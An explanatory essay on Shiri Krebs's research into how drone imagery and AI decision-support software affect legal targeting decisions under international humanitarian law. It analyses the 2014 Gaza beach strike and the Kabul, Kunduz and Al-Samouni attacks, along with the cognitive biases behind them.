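# Shiri Krebs on AI decision-support systems and the law of targeting

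## Shiri Krebs and the law that governs targeting

Shiri Krebs is a professor of law at Deakin University in Australia who studies how people make legal decisions in war and how the technology they use changes those decisions. She chaired the Lieber Society, the American Society of International Law's group on the law of armed conflict, from 2022 to 2025, and became a visiting legal fellow at Australia's foreign ministry in 2024. Much writing on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought, relies on treaties, cases and state practice. Krebs also uses the methods of behavioural science. Her Deakin staff profile, *Professor Shiri Krebs*, lists experiments, surveys, content analysis and interviews.

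Krebs's fullest work on targeting, *Above the law* (2023), is about drone and aircraft imagery. It examines four attacks in which US or Israeli forces killed civilians and later attributed the deaths to error, and it uses the military investigations to work out what the imagery had contributed. Krebs chose this subject partly because other researchers on human–machine interaction had concentrated on technologies such as artificial intelligence and had paid little attention to aerial imagery. The study mentions AI only in passing, but its argument still matters for AI because armed forces now use software that flags and ranks targets. Like the drone feed, this software sits between events on the ground and the person who has to decide whether an attack is lawful.

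### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules on whom and what armed forces may attack are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that neither the United States nor Israel has ratified. Krebs, however, treats its three central principles as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the protections as largely similar in wars between states and in civil wars.

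Suppose a commander believes that an armed group keeps rockets in a house at the edge of a town. A family lives next door.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 48 contains the basic rule, and Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, a building or other object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A house full of rockets meets this test, but the same house would probably fail it if the group had cleared it out a week ago and had no plans to return. A commander who is in doubt must presume under Article 52 that a dwelling is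 not in military use, and under Article 50 that a person is a civilian.

The rockets make the house a lawful target, but the commander must still consider the expected harm to the neighbours. The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Under Article 51, that harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property, and the advantage must be "concrete and direct". The Protocol does not specify how to weigh one against the other. Both are also forecasts, so the commander must estimate how many people are next door and how much losing these rockets would hurt the enemy.

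Article 57 sets out precautions in attack, the duty to do what is feasible to verify targets and to avoid or minimise civilian harm. The duty falls on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Here they would have to do everything feasible to check that the rockets are in the house, and choose a weapon and a method of attack with the neighbours in mind. They would have to warn the family unless circumstances did not permit it. If a second rocket store offered a similar advantage at less risk to civilians, they would have to attack that one instead. The duty continues after the order to strike. If it becomes apparent that the house holds no rockets, or that a dozen children have just arrived next door and the expected harm is now excessive, those responsible must cancel or suspend the attack.

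All three duties depend on what somebody knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. The words "expected", "anticipated" and "feasible" all refer to the moment of decision. When it joined the Protocol, Australia declared that commanders necessarily decide on their assessment of the information from all sources available to them at the relevant time, according to the text in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which Krebs quotes, has a similar standard of good faith and available information. Good faith alone is not enough, since lawyers generally also ask whether the belief was reasonable, and a commander cannot plead ignorance of something a feasible check would have revealed.

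The law is much less clear about how sure the commander must be, and no treaty article sets a percentage of certainty. The Manual rules out treating someone as a target merely for being a man of military age, but it allows an attack when the attacker has "some doubt" about the person or object.

If the commander checks carefully, has good grounds for believing in the rockets, and kills two brothers who were storing olive oil, the attack may still have been lawful. Bombing on a hunch may have been unlawful even if the bombs happen to hit rockets. Krebs's work starts from this feature of the law. Where lawfulness depends on the information available to the decision-maker, a tool that selects and presents that information affects the legal outcome as well as the military one, and an error in the information can lead directly to a decision that all the lawyers present approve.

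### What AI software does between intelligence and strike

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse data and advise the people who make decisions, for example by proposing targets. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide what these systems do into describing, predicting and recommending. The same product can describe a situation by filtering intelligence and flagging what seems relevant, predict where enemy troops will move, and recommend a target and a way of attacking it.

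They follow the software through a targeting cycle of four phases. Commanders first set the goals of the campaign. In mid-2025, Blanchard and Bruun thought meaningful AI support for this phase was still mostly a hope, apart from indirect influence through wargames. The next phase is target identification, where reported use has attracted the most attention. Software can compare a person's daily movements and habits with those of people already under suspicion and add the person to a list when the patterns correlate. In the case of the rocket store, a program might flag the house because vans that stopped at two known stores also stop there, then rank it above forty other buildings. It might then suggest a munition and estimate the civilian harm. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, purportedly trained partly on military doctrine and IHL.

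During the mission, software can track a target's location. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when someone on a target list reaches a given place. After the strike, AI can help analysts assess the damage, and their findings may inform the choice of the next targets, since the phases overlap and repeat in practice.

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025) divides the process by the kind of question the software helps to answer: legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. Roughly, these correspond to what sort of person or thing the law allows a force to attack, whether a particular person or thing is of that sort, and where that person or thing is now. The separation is useful because an error at one step can affect later ones. A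 program that locates people can work perfectly and still lead a pilot to the wrong man if an earlier program misclassified him.

The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes AI decision-support systems as fully integrated into contemporary armed conflicts, where they are used mainly before force is applied, in planning, targeting and the evaluation of attacks.

An autonomous weapon, unlike a decision-support system, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. It works from target profiles that people programmed in advance, and it need not contain any AI (some writers count landmines). Blanchard and Bruun confine autonomous weapons to the execution phase of the cycle, whereas decision support can appear in all four phases. They also distinguish how the two cause harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless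 something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system kills no one until a person believes the output and acts on it.

Changing a system's mode can move it across the boundary. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. The hardware is the same in both. Blanchard and Bruun therefore suggest that policymakers look at how a force has configured a system and who must authorise what, as well as at its nominal category.

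In theory, decision support is safer than an autonomous weapon because a person decides whether to act on its output. How much safer depends on whether that person can notice a bad output and is willing to challenge, correct or ignore it. Krebs has the most to offer on this question, which is an empirical one about how people behave under pressure.

### Three ways a tool can mislead the person using it

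Krebs uses the term "aerial visuals" for images and live video from drones and other aircraft that inform military decisions. She sorts their limitations into technical, cognitive and human-technical ones. She built this scheme for imagery, so applying it to an AI system that recommends targets extends it, though in places only slightly.

Technical limitations come from the equipment and exist whoever is watching. A camera covers only some of the ground, some of the time. Infrared sensors pick up body heat in the dark but lose colour, so a crew relying on them may be unable to see the red cross that marks a hospital. Many feeds have no sound, buildings hide the people inside them, and sensors break down. Over the rocket store, a drone might show two men unloading a van but not the family behind the neighbours' wall. All evidence is partial, but Krebs worries that the viewer gets little sign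 of what is missing, because what the camera did capture is vivid and holds the attention.

Cognitive limitations are distortions in how people judge evidence, whether it comes from a drone or an informer. Either a person or an algorithm must interpret the images, and Krebs notes that the algorithm also carries human input through its design and training. She draws on psychological research to identify the biases most likely to matter. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence that supports what one already believes, or to interpret evidence that way, so an analyst who expects rockets sees rockets in the van. Availability bias makes an event seem likelier because an example, such as last week's rocket attack, comes easily to mind. Under representativeness bias, people judge by resemblance and neglect the odds. For example, they take two men with a van for insurgents because they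 look like the insurgents in a training exercise, although most men with vans are not insurgents. Anchoring is the failure to move far enough from a first estimate. If the initial report lists nobody next door, a later count of civilians will tend to be too low.

Overconfidence, the tendency to be surer of a judgement than the evidence justifies, adds to these, and expertise does not eliminate it. Krebs cites work by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, who found that experts believed they could estimate failure rates far more precisely than they could, and tended to overlook how human error affects technological systems.

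The labels overlap considerably. Confirmation bias and anchoring would both explain why an analyst held on to the rocket theory all afternoon, and an investigator relying on later interviews can seldom tell them apart. It seems safer to treat the list as a set of plausible mechanisms than as an explanation of any particular strike.

Human-technical limitations arise, or get worse, when people and machines work together. One is salience, which makes some information, such as live video, draw attention away from the rest. Krebs points to a simulation in which nearly all participants missed important changes that reached them through other channels but did not show up in the imagery. Another is automation bias, the tendency to trust machine output more than its reliability warrants. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, whom Krebs cites, observed that a person may even take the absence of a warning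 about a protected site as implicit approval to attack. In the case of the house at the edge of town, an operator who sees no alert could conclude that no school or clinic stands nearby, when the database may be out of date.

Automation bias is also the part of Krebs's scheme that applies most easily to AI. Blanchard and Bruun, writing about decision-support systems, give the same bias as a reason why the human may become a "passive approver" of the system's recommendations.

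De-skilling, the loss of human ability that comes from leaving a task to a machine, happens more slowly. Crews who have learned to find threats through a sensor may judge badly when it fails, which is when their own judgement matters most.

Krebs's last human-technical limitation is objectification, the reduction of people to objects. A viewer high above misses differences between individuals that a person on the ground would notice at once, and fits people into a few functional categories: male or female, civilian or combatant, peaceful or fighting. Krebs can cite experiments for salience and automation bias, but the case for objectification rests mostly on critical theorists such as Donna Haraway and Derek Gregory, who dispute that a view from above is neutral. The claim may still be right, and some targeting software does sort people into categories almost literally. But objectification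 is harder to test than the other two, and harder to separate from the distance and hostility that war produces anyway.

In practice the three kinds of limitation combine. The sensor leaves a gap, the analyst fills it with what they already expect, and the vivid display discourages anyone from checking.

Krebs argues that armed forces can and should use aerial visuals much better than they do. She does not claim that they decide better without the visuals, which supply essential information about the battlefield, the target and any civilians within range. But she warns that these benefits can easily mask the blind spots. A commander watching drone video of a rocket store may feel surer than the video warrants, and so not radio a patrol that passed that morning and saw a family next door.

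## The 2014 Gaza beach strike and the three legal duties

On 16 July 2014 Israeli forces mistook a group of boys at Gaza harbour for Hamas fighters and fired two missiles at them, killing four. Krebs returns to this strike when she explains how imagery affects an attacker's legal duties.

Israel has not released the materials of its military investigation. Krebs worked mainly from the state's response to a petition in the High Court of Justice and from a letter by the Attorney General's office. Officials wrote both documents to defend a decision not to prosecute, so their concessions are fairly reliable, but the gaps in their account are hard to interpret.

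### What happened on the beach

On 15 July, Israeli forces hit a container in a harbour compound where they suspected Hamas of storing ammunition. The next day, eight days into the war, they received intelligence that Hamas operatives would gather in the compound to prepare an attack, and they sent armed drones to watch it.

At about four in the afternoon, the drone operators saw several figures run into the compound towards the container. Based on the video, the forces "incriminated" the figures, military jargon for classifying them as Hamas operatives. They estimated that an attack would harm no civilians. The first missile killed one boy, and the others fled towards the public beach. The operators then said over the radio that they were unsure where the compound ended, and that firing at people on the beach might put civilians in more danger. As far as Krebs can tell from the filings,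 nobody answered them. The second missile hit the boys as they ran outside the compound and killed three more.

Ismail, Ahed and Zakaria Bakr were ten years old and Mohammed Bakr was eleven. The strike also injured four other children. The drone team had counted only three or four figures, and Krebs suggests that the operators lost sight of the children playing nearby because they had zoomed in on those figures.

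The state gave four reasons why the forces had believed they were looking at Hamas operatives. They had the intelligence about the meeting. They thought the compound was fenced and that only Hamas could enter it. They supposed that the figures had come to fetch ammunition from the container. And Hamas had raided an Israeli base at Zikim, so another raid seemed likely. (Krebs's article dates the Zikim raid to 7 August, which must be a slip if the raid influenced anyone on 16 July.)

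None of this explains why the operators mistook ten-year-olds for adults. A naval intelligence officer testified that children and men run differently, and that he "had a feeling we hit adults". The only visible sign Krebs found in the filings was that the figures moved "swiftly". She calls this a strange criterion, since children run about on beaches and trained fighters may move slowly out of caution. The boys were also scattered, whereas one might expect fighters to keep some order. She infers that confirmation bias, and perhaps the recent attack on the container, influenced what the operators saw. That is plausible, but the filings cannot prove it, because an honest misreading of a poor image would have left much the same record.

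The families and human rights organisations pressed for an investigation. In June 2015 the Military Judge Advocate closed it without criminal charges, concluding that the attack violated neither Israeli nor international law. The Attorney General dismissed an appeal in September 2019. The High Court refused the petition on 24 April 2022, after reviewing confidential intelligence in a hearing without the petitioners. That intelligence may have strengthened the state's case, but outsiders cannot assess it.

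### Three pathways from the drone to the law

Krebs distinguishes three ways in which aerial visuals influence how armed forces apply the law.

The simplest role of these systems is to supply facts. A commander needs a belief about who the figures are to apply distinction, and about who else is within range to apply proportionality. At the harbour, most of these beliefs came from the drone. The forces believed that adult fighters were alone in a closed compound, and on that basis the attack looked lawful.

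Imagery also changes what the law requires, because the duty of precautions extends to what is feasible, and feasibility depends partly on equipment. Krebs cites the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who argued in 2005 that parties to the same war may bear different burdens of care because their technology differs. An army with drones can be obliged to look where an army without them could not, which presumably often helps civilians. But at the harbour the state treated the drone as a core element of its precautions and cited its use as evidence that the forces had checked for civilians. A tool that raises the standard of care can also become the accepted way of meeting it, even when it works poorly for the particular task.

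The last pathway concerns doubt, since IHL sets no fixed level of certainty. Israel's Supreme Court came fairly close to setting one in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, where Justice Beinisch wrote that the information identifying a target must be "well based, strong, and convincing". But someone still has to judge whether the information is convincing, and Krebs argues that live video can make people more certain than it should. After the first missile, the operators doubted whether the area outside the picture was clear of civilians, but they do not seem to have doubted that the running figures they had already seen were Hamas operatives.

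### One picture, used three times

Krebs finds that these pathways together form a circle. The forces used drone video to identify some running figures as a threat. They then relied on the same video as their precaution against hitting civilians and to estimate that the attack would cause no collateral damage. If the operators had misread the figures, the later steps were unlikely to reveal the mistake, because each relied on the same reading.

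Suppose each of three checks misses a child one time in ten. If the checks are independent, all three would miss the child about once in a thousand cases. But if they all depend on the same interpretation of one video, they would all miss the child about one time in ten, even if the staff treat them as separate legal duties.

Krebs slightly overstates the video's role when she attributes the threat to it. The drones were there because of earlier intelligence about a meeting of operatives, though only the video connected that intelligence to these particular people. The fence might have provided a separate check. The forces believed that a fence and a guarded gate closed off the compound, but nobody used the drone to confirm this, and Krebs found no sign that they consulted any other up-to-date source on access from the beach.

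In the state's own evidence, a military expert with experience of similar attacks reviewed the video and concluded that it was "very difficult to identify that these are not adults". The state also maintained that the forces could not have recognised the figures as children. This helps the operators, who could hardly be at fault for missing what the video did not let them see. But if boys and men look alike on a screen, the fact that a figure looks like a man is very weak evidence that he is one. The video could show that people were present and where they were heading, but it could not do much to establish that they were adults. The belief that they were fighters must have rested largely on what the forces expected beforehand. Krebs asks why the forces chose such a tool as their main precaution, and she found no answer in the state's response.

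### The dispute with Schmitt and Schauss

Lawyers have tried to say more exactly how uncertainty should affect a decision to attack. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the idea of a single threshold such as "more likely than not". They propose that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and they express the test for identifying a target as an inequality:

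*value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it*

The probability on the left combines the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the weapon will kill or damage it, and the strength of the link between that result and the wider military effect. The probability on the right combines the chance of misidentification with the chance that the weapon kills the wrong person. A senior commander may therefore be a lawful target at a level of doubt that would rule out attacking a junior fighter.

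Krebs objects that this model, though presented as a "cognitive framework", leaves out cognition. It assumes a rational decision-maker who can weigh the variables and receives seemingly objective information about them. She would extend it to include cognitive biases and the distortions that come from working with machines.

Putting numbers into the inequality shows how much such distortions could matter, although Schmitt and Schauss warn strongly against doing so. When the target is a person, the weapon's chance of killing is usually the same on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. If we also assume that the target's death would certainly bring the desired effect, only the odds of correct identification remain. At 95 per cent confidence these odds are 19 to 1, so the attack passes the test unless the commander gives the mistaken death at least 19 times the weight of the military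 effect. At 60 per cent the odds are only 1.5 to 1. A crew that feels 95 per cent sure when the evidence supports only 60 per cent has therefore relaxed the test more than twelvefold without noticing.

In a related formula for precautions, Schmitt and Schauss treat a precaution as not feasible if its likely military disadvantage is excessive relative to the civilian harm at stake, again adjusted for probability. If the staff have mistakenly concluded from a video that no civilians are nearby, they will estimate the harm at stake as close to zero, and this mistake will make even a short delay to look again seem excessive.

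Schmitt and Schauss were describing what the law should require of a reasonable commander, and evidence that real commanders reason badly does not refute such a standard. They also call their thoughts tentative and leave it to others to decide when certainty is sufficient. But they do make assumptions about the value of information. In one example, they suppose that live video of an insurgent leader entering a building will produce more certainty than a human source's report from several days earlier. It surely will, but Krebs would ask how much of the extra certainty is justified. It may well be justified for a recognised individual walking through a door, but it was not for the unidentified figures at the harbour.

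The two positions are compatible if a reasonable commander is someone who knows how video affects people and allows for it. Krebs calls for extending the framework, so she seems to accept that much of it can stay.

### Doubt and visual checks in the US Law of War Manual

The US Law of War Manual does not govern Israeli forces, but Krebs uses it because it deals with doubt and imagery in unusual detail. An attacker who still has some doubt must take feasible precautions to verify the target. Since July 2023, the Manual has listed visual identification through surveillance and reconnaissance platforms as a precaution that may be feasible. Krebs is concerned that more imagery can also create new uncertainty about what the sensor missed and how the analyst interpreted the images.

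The same revision changed the department's position on civilian status. The 2015 Manual stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists" in customary law. Decision-makers must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. Duke University's *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) defends the older view that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. The 2015 Manual also warned that a presumption could encourage defenders to mix with civilians. The new rule would help little in a case like the Bakr strike, because a crew convinced by its video would think the available information had already overcome the presumption.

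The 2023 text still appears to be in force. As of late November 2026, none of the newest articles in Just Security's *Law of War Manual* collection mentioned another edition. This is only indirect evidence, and the department could have made a smaller change without attracting comment.

The revised Manual lists practices that reduce cognitive bias, such as training and red-teaming (having people challenge a plan from the other side), as examples of precautions that go beyond what the law requires. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a legal commentary on the changes, disputes this. It argues that if a force knows that bias leads it to misidentify targets, and knows that certain practices reduce the bias, then the legal duty to take feasible precautions includes those practices. This seems right, at least where the practices impose little burden and have been shown to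 work. On this reading, Krebs could base her psychological argument on existing law rather than a new treaty rule. She would need evidence that a particular remedy improves identification and that the force could have used it.

### Collateral damage estimates as a data practice

Proportionality depends on a forecast of civilian harm, which modern forces often make with software. Krebs examined this in a blog post, *Show Justice* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021), and then in a longer article. Both use a fictional example from the 2015 film *Eye in the Sky*, in which a British colonel wants to strike militants in Nairobi, but a nine-year-old girl, Alia, is selling bread nearby. The targeting sergeant calculates a 45 to 65 per cent chance that the missile will kill her. The colonel needs a figure below 50 and presses him until he moves the aim point and reports 45. The strike goes ahead and Alia dies.

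Krebs (2022), in *Drone-Cinema, Data Practices, and the Narrative of IHL*, argues that the first estimate, made before the colonel applied pressure, deserves suspicion too. Like the revised one, it came from people and software making choices together, and it rested on assumptions that nobody in the film examines, including the assumption that Alia was the only civilian at risk. Because the film treats the colonel's pressure as the scandal, the ordinary method looks neutral, and most viewers will think that he corrupted a sound estimate.

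Krebs calls the estimate a data practice, meaning a routine way of collecting, classifying and calculating that creates the facts to which lawyers then apply the rule. Once there is a number, discussion turns to it and away from other options. The colonel claims to have done everything in her power for Alia after an adjustment to the calculation, although Kenyan ground forces were ready to act and she could have called off the attack. People can also keep relying on an estimate after the facts behind it have changed. After the first missile, most of the militants are dead and Alia lies wounded, unable to leave. The colonel orders a second missile even though both sides of the proportionality assessment have changed.

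Krebs chose this film because experts in IHL had praised its accuracy and the ICRC had put it on a list of recommended viewing. A film cannot show how real armies calculate collateral damage, but this one is some evidence of what those experts take for granted. Krebs is also mistaken when she argues in the blog post that an accurate assessment would have given Alia a 100 per cent chance of dying, because she did die. A single death does not show that a forecast of 65 per cent was wrong. Testing such forecasts requires comparing many of them with their outcomes, which is a good reason for armed forces to keep records of both.

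The harbour strike still resembles the film at the point where Krebs's argument is strongest. The Israeli forces had estimated that an attack inside what they believed was a closed compound would cause no collateral damage. By the time of the second missile, the operators had said they were worried about civilians, and the targets were on a public beach, where the estimate for the compound did not apply.

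### The objection from hindsight

The Attorney General's office acknowledged that an observer on the ground could easily see that the figures were children. Journalists at a nearby hotel had photographed them minutes earlier. But the office maintained that the attack's legality must be judged from the perspective of the person who approved it, who was relying on aerial images.

This is broadly correct as a statement of the law. Krebs accepts that the outcome does not decide whether a planned attack was lawful, and she would keep that protection for individuals. She also admits that her study examines errors in hindsight and leaves out cases where imagery helped commanders decide well. The study therefore cannot show how often drone video misleads people.

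Some of Krebs's criticism depends on hindsight. The hotel photographs are relevant to the approving officer's decision only if he could have obtained them. The boys' age does not prove that the crew were biased or careless, and nothing she cites would support convicting a particular operator.

If the drone's sensor could not distinguish a boy from a man, the people who chose it as the main check on civilian presence could have found that out before 16 July. They could also have found out the condition of the fence. The duty to verify a target falls on those who plan an attack as well as those who approve it, so an approving officer may have acted reasonably on poor information while the force as a whole failed to take a feasible precaution.

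The radio message is even harder to dismiss as hindsight. The state cited it as evidence that the operators had treated the risk to civilians carefully, but it also proves that someone had noticed the risk before the second missile. It is unclear from the filings Krebs read how long the operators had to wait for a reply, perhaps only seconds. Even so, they could have held their fire unless waiting carried a serious military disadvantage, and the figures were already running away.

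## Kabul, Kunduz and the Al-Samouni house: errors, accountability and reform

The operators at Gaza harbour had very little time to identify the people they were watching, but American forces in Kabul killed the wrong people even with about eight hours of video from several drones.

### Eight hours over Kabul

On 26 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, there was a deadly attack at Kabul's airport. Intelligence reports warned that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, planned another assault there using a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. On 29 August, analysts watching drone video saw a white Corolla drive to a compound they associated with the group and followed it for the rest of the day. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old electrical engineer and father of seven who had worked for an aid organisation since 2006.

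Krebs reconstructs the day from 66 partly redacted pages of the military's investigation, which US Central Command released in January 2023 after the *New York Times* sued. Ahmadi drove around the city, made several stops, and picked up and dropped off other men. Analysts called his driving "evasive" and his route "erratic", and thought both resembled how ISIS-K cells had avoided security cameras before earlier attacks. They saw him carefully load water containers into the car and concluded from their size and apparent weight that they were explosives. A motorcycle appeared nearby, as the warning had led the analysts to expect. When the car pulled into the courtyard of a house, someone shut the gate behind it and someone walked up to it. The analysts took the house for a likely staging point and the people there for members of the plot.

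As at the harbour, a sign that fits innocent people as well as attackers is weak evidence. Nearly everyone who has a gate shuts it, so a shut gate is little evidence of a bomber. If a thousand white Corollas were on Kabul's roads that day (an invented figure) and one carried a bomb, a car picked by make and colour alone would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the right one. The visit to the suspect compound should have raised that chance considerably, but the stops, the passengers and the careful loading should have raised it very little, because an aid worker's day includes them too. The analysts seem to have counted each as further confirmation, so they believed they had more evidence the longer they watched.

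Investigators attributed the mistake to confirmation bias. Krebs adds that the first identification may have served as an anchor, and that the recent airport attack may have made another bombing seem more likely than it was. Her account is better supported here than in the harbour case, because the military made the main diagnosis itself and its investigators had interviewed the analysts. One analyst recalled that "the risk of failure to prevent an imminent attack weighed heavily". That fear is not in itself a bias, since someone who fears a car bomb may reasonably act on less certainty than usual, as the Schmitt and Schauss inequality allows, but it does not make a particular driver any more likely to be the bomber.

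After commanders had approved the strike, a new intelligence report arrived from a source other than the video. According to this report, the target would delay the attack until the next day. IHL does not require a threat to be imminent before a force may attack a fighter, but urgency does affect which precautions are feasible, and the report suggested there was time for more of them. Those involved set the report aside because they did not want to lose sight of the car. Krebs sees this as the effect of salience. It may also have been a deliberate choice, since losing track of a real car bomb in a city would have been dangerous. The case for salience is stronger for the preceding hours, because Krebs found no sign that anyone had checked the number plate or tried to identify the driver during that time. However, the file is partly redacted, so the lack of evidence for these checks is not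 conclusive.

Trees and an overhang hid part of the courtyard, and the video was too poor to show civilians in or near it. One analyst eventually noticed more movement from the house but "did not have time to react". The strike killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

The military at first called the Kabul strike a "righteous strike". After a *New York Times* investigation cast doubt on that account, a senior Air Force review accepted that all the dead were civilians. It blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias, and found no violation of law. In December 2021 the defence secretary decided not to punish anyone. Central Command's investigators had described the errors as "unavoidable given the circumstances". Krebs objects that those circumstances included a decision to rely so heavily on aerial video. The errors are also hard to call unavoidable if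 confirmation bias caused them, because a military can take steps to reduce it. In August 2022 the Pentagon ordered a review of training for imagery analysts, partly to address this bias.

### The hospital at Kunduz

Much of the equipment failed in the Afghan city of Kunduz on 3 October 2015, unlike in Kabul, where most of it worked. The crew aboard an AC-130, a US gunship, took off in a hurry to support ground troops. They left without the normal briefing, and the list of protected sites had not fully loaded into the aircraft's systems. The equipment for sending video and messages then failed. The crew flew a wider orbit than planned because they believed they were under threat, and this made the targeting system less precise.

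As a result, the sensor operator found an empty field where the target should have been. The crew knew they were looking for a "large building", so they searched nearby and found a compound about 300 metres to the south, which was a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF).

The navigator questioned the distance between the two locations. The operator pointed the sensors at the original coordinates again, and this time found the right building, which looked to the operator like a prison. The operator was also concerned that nobody at the first compound was doing anything hostile. The crew asked for a clearer description and learned that the target had an outer wall, several buildings and an arch-shaped gate. The hospital's gate had a covered overhang. The crew discussed whether this counted as an arch, then settled on the hospital. It was about two in the morning, and their infrared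 sensors showed the building but not the MSF flag on it. The attack killed 42 staff and patients.

Krebs points out that the crew checked for a gate when they might have checked for fighters or weapons. This is a convincing example of confirmation bias, since many large compounds would have had a gate. Her suggestion that reliance on technology had eroded the crew's judgement is weaker. Even a crew with their skills intact might lose their bearings at night with faulty sensors, and the navigator did notice that something was wrong.

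Investigators listed twelve technical failures alongside the human errors. A NATO inquiry found no evidence that the ground commander or the crew knew the compound was a medical facility. The US military opened no criminal investigation, but it took administrative or disciplinary measures against sixteen people for poor communication, coordination and situational awareness. These failings can be established without proof of intent.

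### Firewood at the Al-Samouni house

On 4 January 2009, during an Israeli offensive in Gaza, soldiers ordered members of the Al-Samouni family to leave their homes and gather in a relative's house. About a hundred people, most of them women and children, gathered there. Early the next morning, five men stepped outside to collect firewood for baking bread. Officers in a war room, looking at grainy drone images, mistook the long pieces of wood for rocket-propelled grenades. The first projectile killed two of the men. Within five minutes, two or three more hit the house, killing another nineteen people and injuring nineteen.

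The army had the information it needed to doubt the image, since its own troops had sent the family there. Krebs infers that the apparent threat in the drone image drew attention away from communications with the ground battalion. But the investigation does not establish whether anyone in the war room considered those communications, or whether anyone estimated the civilian harm. If the relevant message never reached the decision-maker, this was an ordinary failure to pass on information.

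A United Nations fact-finding mission led by the judge Richard Goldstone concluded that the attack was an intentional strike on civilians and might be a crime against humanity. The Israeli investigators did not dispute the sequence of events, but added that an image had been misread. Goldstone accepted that explanation in a newspaper article in 2011, and the military prosecution closed the case in May 2012. The legal assessment changed from a possible crime against humanity to a mistake because the investigators gave a different account of what a commander had believed.

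Armies have a reason to prefer a misread image as the explanation for an attack, because it damages them less than admitting the attack was deliberate or reckless. This affects how much the cases can prove. Krebs searched military reports and media coverage from 2002 to 2022 for attacks in which aerial visuals had played a central part in the error. She chose the two most recent cases from each country on which she could collect detailed information. The central role of visuals in all four cases is therefore a result of how she selected them, not a finding.

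Krebs calls this evidence anecdotal, and four cases chosen because they went wrong cannot show how often such errors occur. Measuring the error rate would require knowing how many strikes relied on video, how many of those hit the wrong people, and how many others a crew called off because the video showed a child. The cases do show in detail how a particular mistake got past several people who could have stopped it.

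### Why an honest mistake is rarely a crime

As with the harbour strike, none of these three attacks led to a criminal trial. The most obvious charge would be the war crime of intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), a conviction normally requires both intent and knowledge. The forces in Kabul intended to destroy the car and kill its driver, but they believed he was a bomber, so they did not intend to attack a civilian.

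Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, apply similar reasoning to an operator who trusts a faulty AI recommendation. Because the operator meant to hit the designated target, Scharf and Bazzy ask whether relying on the system was a reasonable mistake of fact. The Rome Statute is, if anything, more lenient. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it negates the required mental element, and the text does not require the mistake to be reasonable. Recklessness, meaning foreseeing a risk and accepting it, is not normally enough for a conviction. The ICC reaffirmed this in its case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025).

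Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the ICC, and their own authorities handled these cases. National law can be stricter than the ICC's. Israeli prosecutors said the Al-Samouni deaths had not resulted from haste and negligence of a kind that would indicate criminal responsibility, so they at least considered negligence.

An attack may therefore breach IHL without anyone having committed a crime, for instance because a commander skipped a feasible check. There may also be no single person whose conduct was bad enough to prosecute. In Kabul, some people supplied the warning about a Corolla, others interpreted the video, and others approved the strike, with each group relying on what the one before had passed on.

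### Untraceable algorithms

Krebs has said that AI could make accountability harder still. On a panel in Canberra, she said AI-based algorithms evolve along their own path, so people cannot trace their reasoning afterwards. An algorithm could then make life-and-death decisions and be "completely unaccountable", she said, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Aussies grappling with AI’s role in cyber threat decision making*.

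Krebs has a point that AI can make errors harder to investigate. In Kabul, investigators could ask the analysts why they had taken careful loading as a sign of explosives, and the answers helped to diagnose the bias. If a machine-learning system had scored Ahmadi's driving as suspicious, investigators might have found nobody who could explain the score.

"Completely" is too strong for a decision-support system, because a person still approves the strike, and other people chose the system, tested it and decided how much checking its output needed. Investigators can question all of them. They can also rerun the system on the same data if the force has kept the data and the exact version of the software. People's explanations can also be wrong, since an analyst may sincerely misremember why he thought a car looked suspicious.

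The Kabul strike also shows the limits of traceability. Investigators reconstructed the human reasoning in some detail, but nobody was punished. Being able to explain how an error happened is useful for preventing others, but it does not make anyone legally answerable.

### Krebs's five proposals

Krebs ends her study with five proposals for armed forces. She draws them from the four cases together and does not say which proposal would have prevented which error, so matching one to a particular strike is the reader's interpretation.

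Krebs first wants forces to be more open with decision-makers about the limits of their data, including a sensor's blind spots. In Kabul, a display that marked the parts of the courtyard hidden by trees and the overhang would have made it harder to mistakenly conclude that no civilians were there because none were visible.

Her second proposal is to pass disagreements about what an image means up to the person who decides. At Kunduz the navigator's doubt led to a question about what the target looked like, but the person giving final approval needed to know that the crew had found two candidate buildings and were about to attack the one that was not at the coordinates. When the crew asked for that approval, nobody realised that their description did not fit the building the ground troops had requested.

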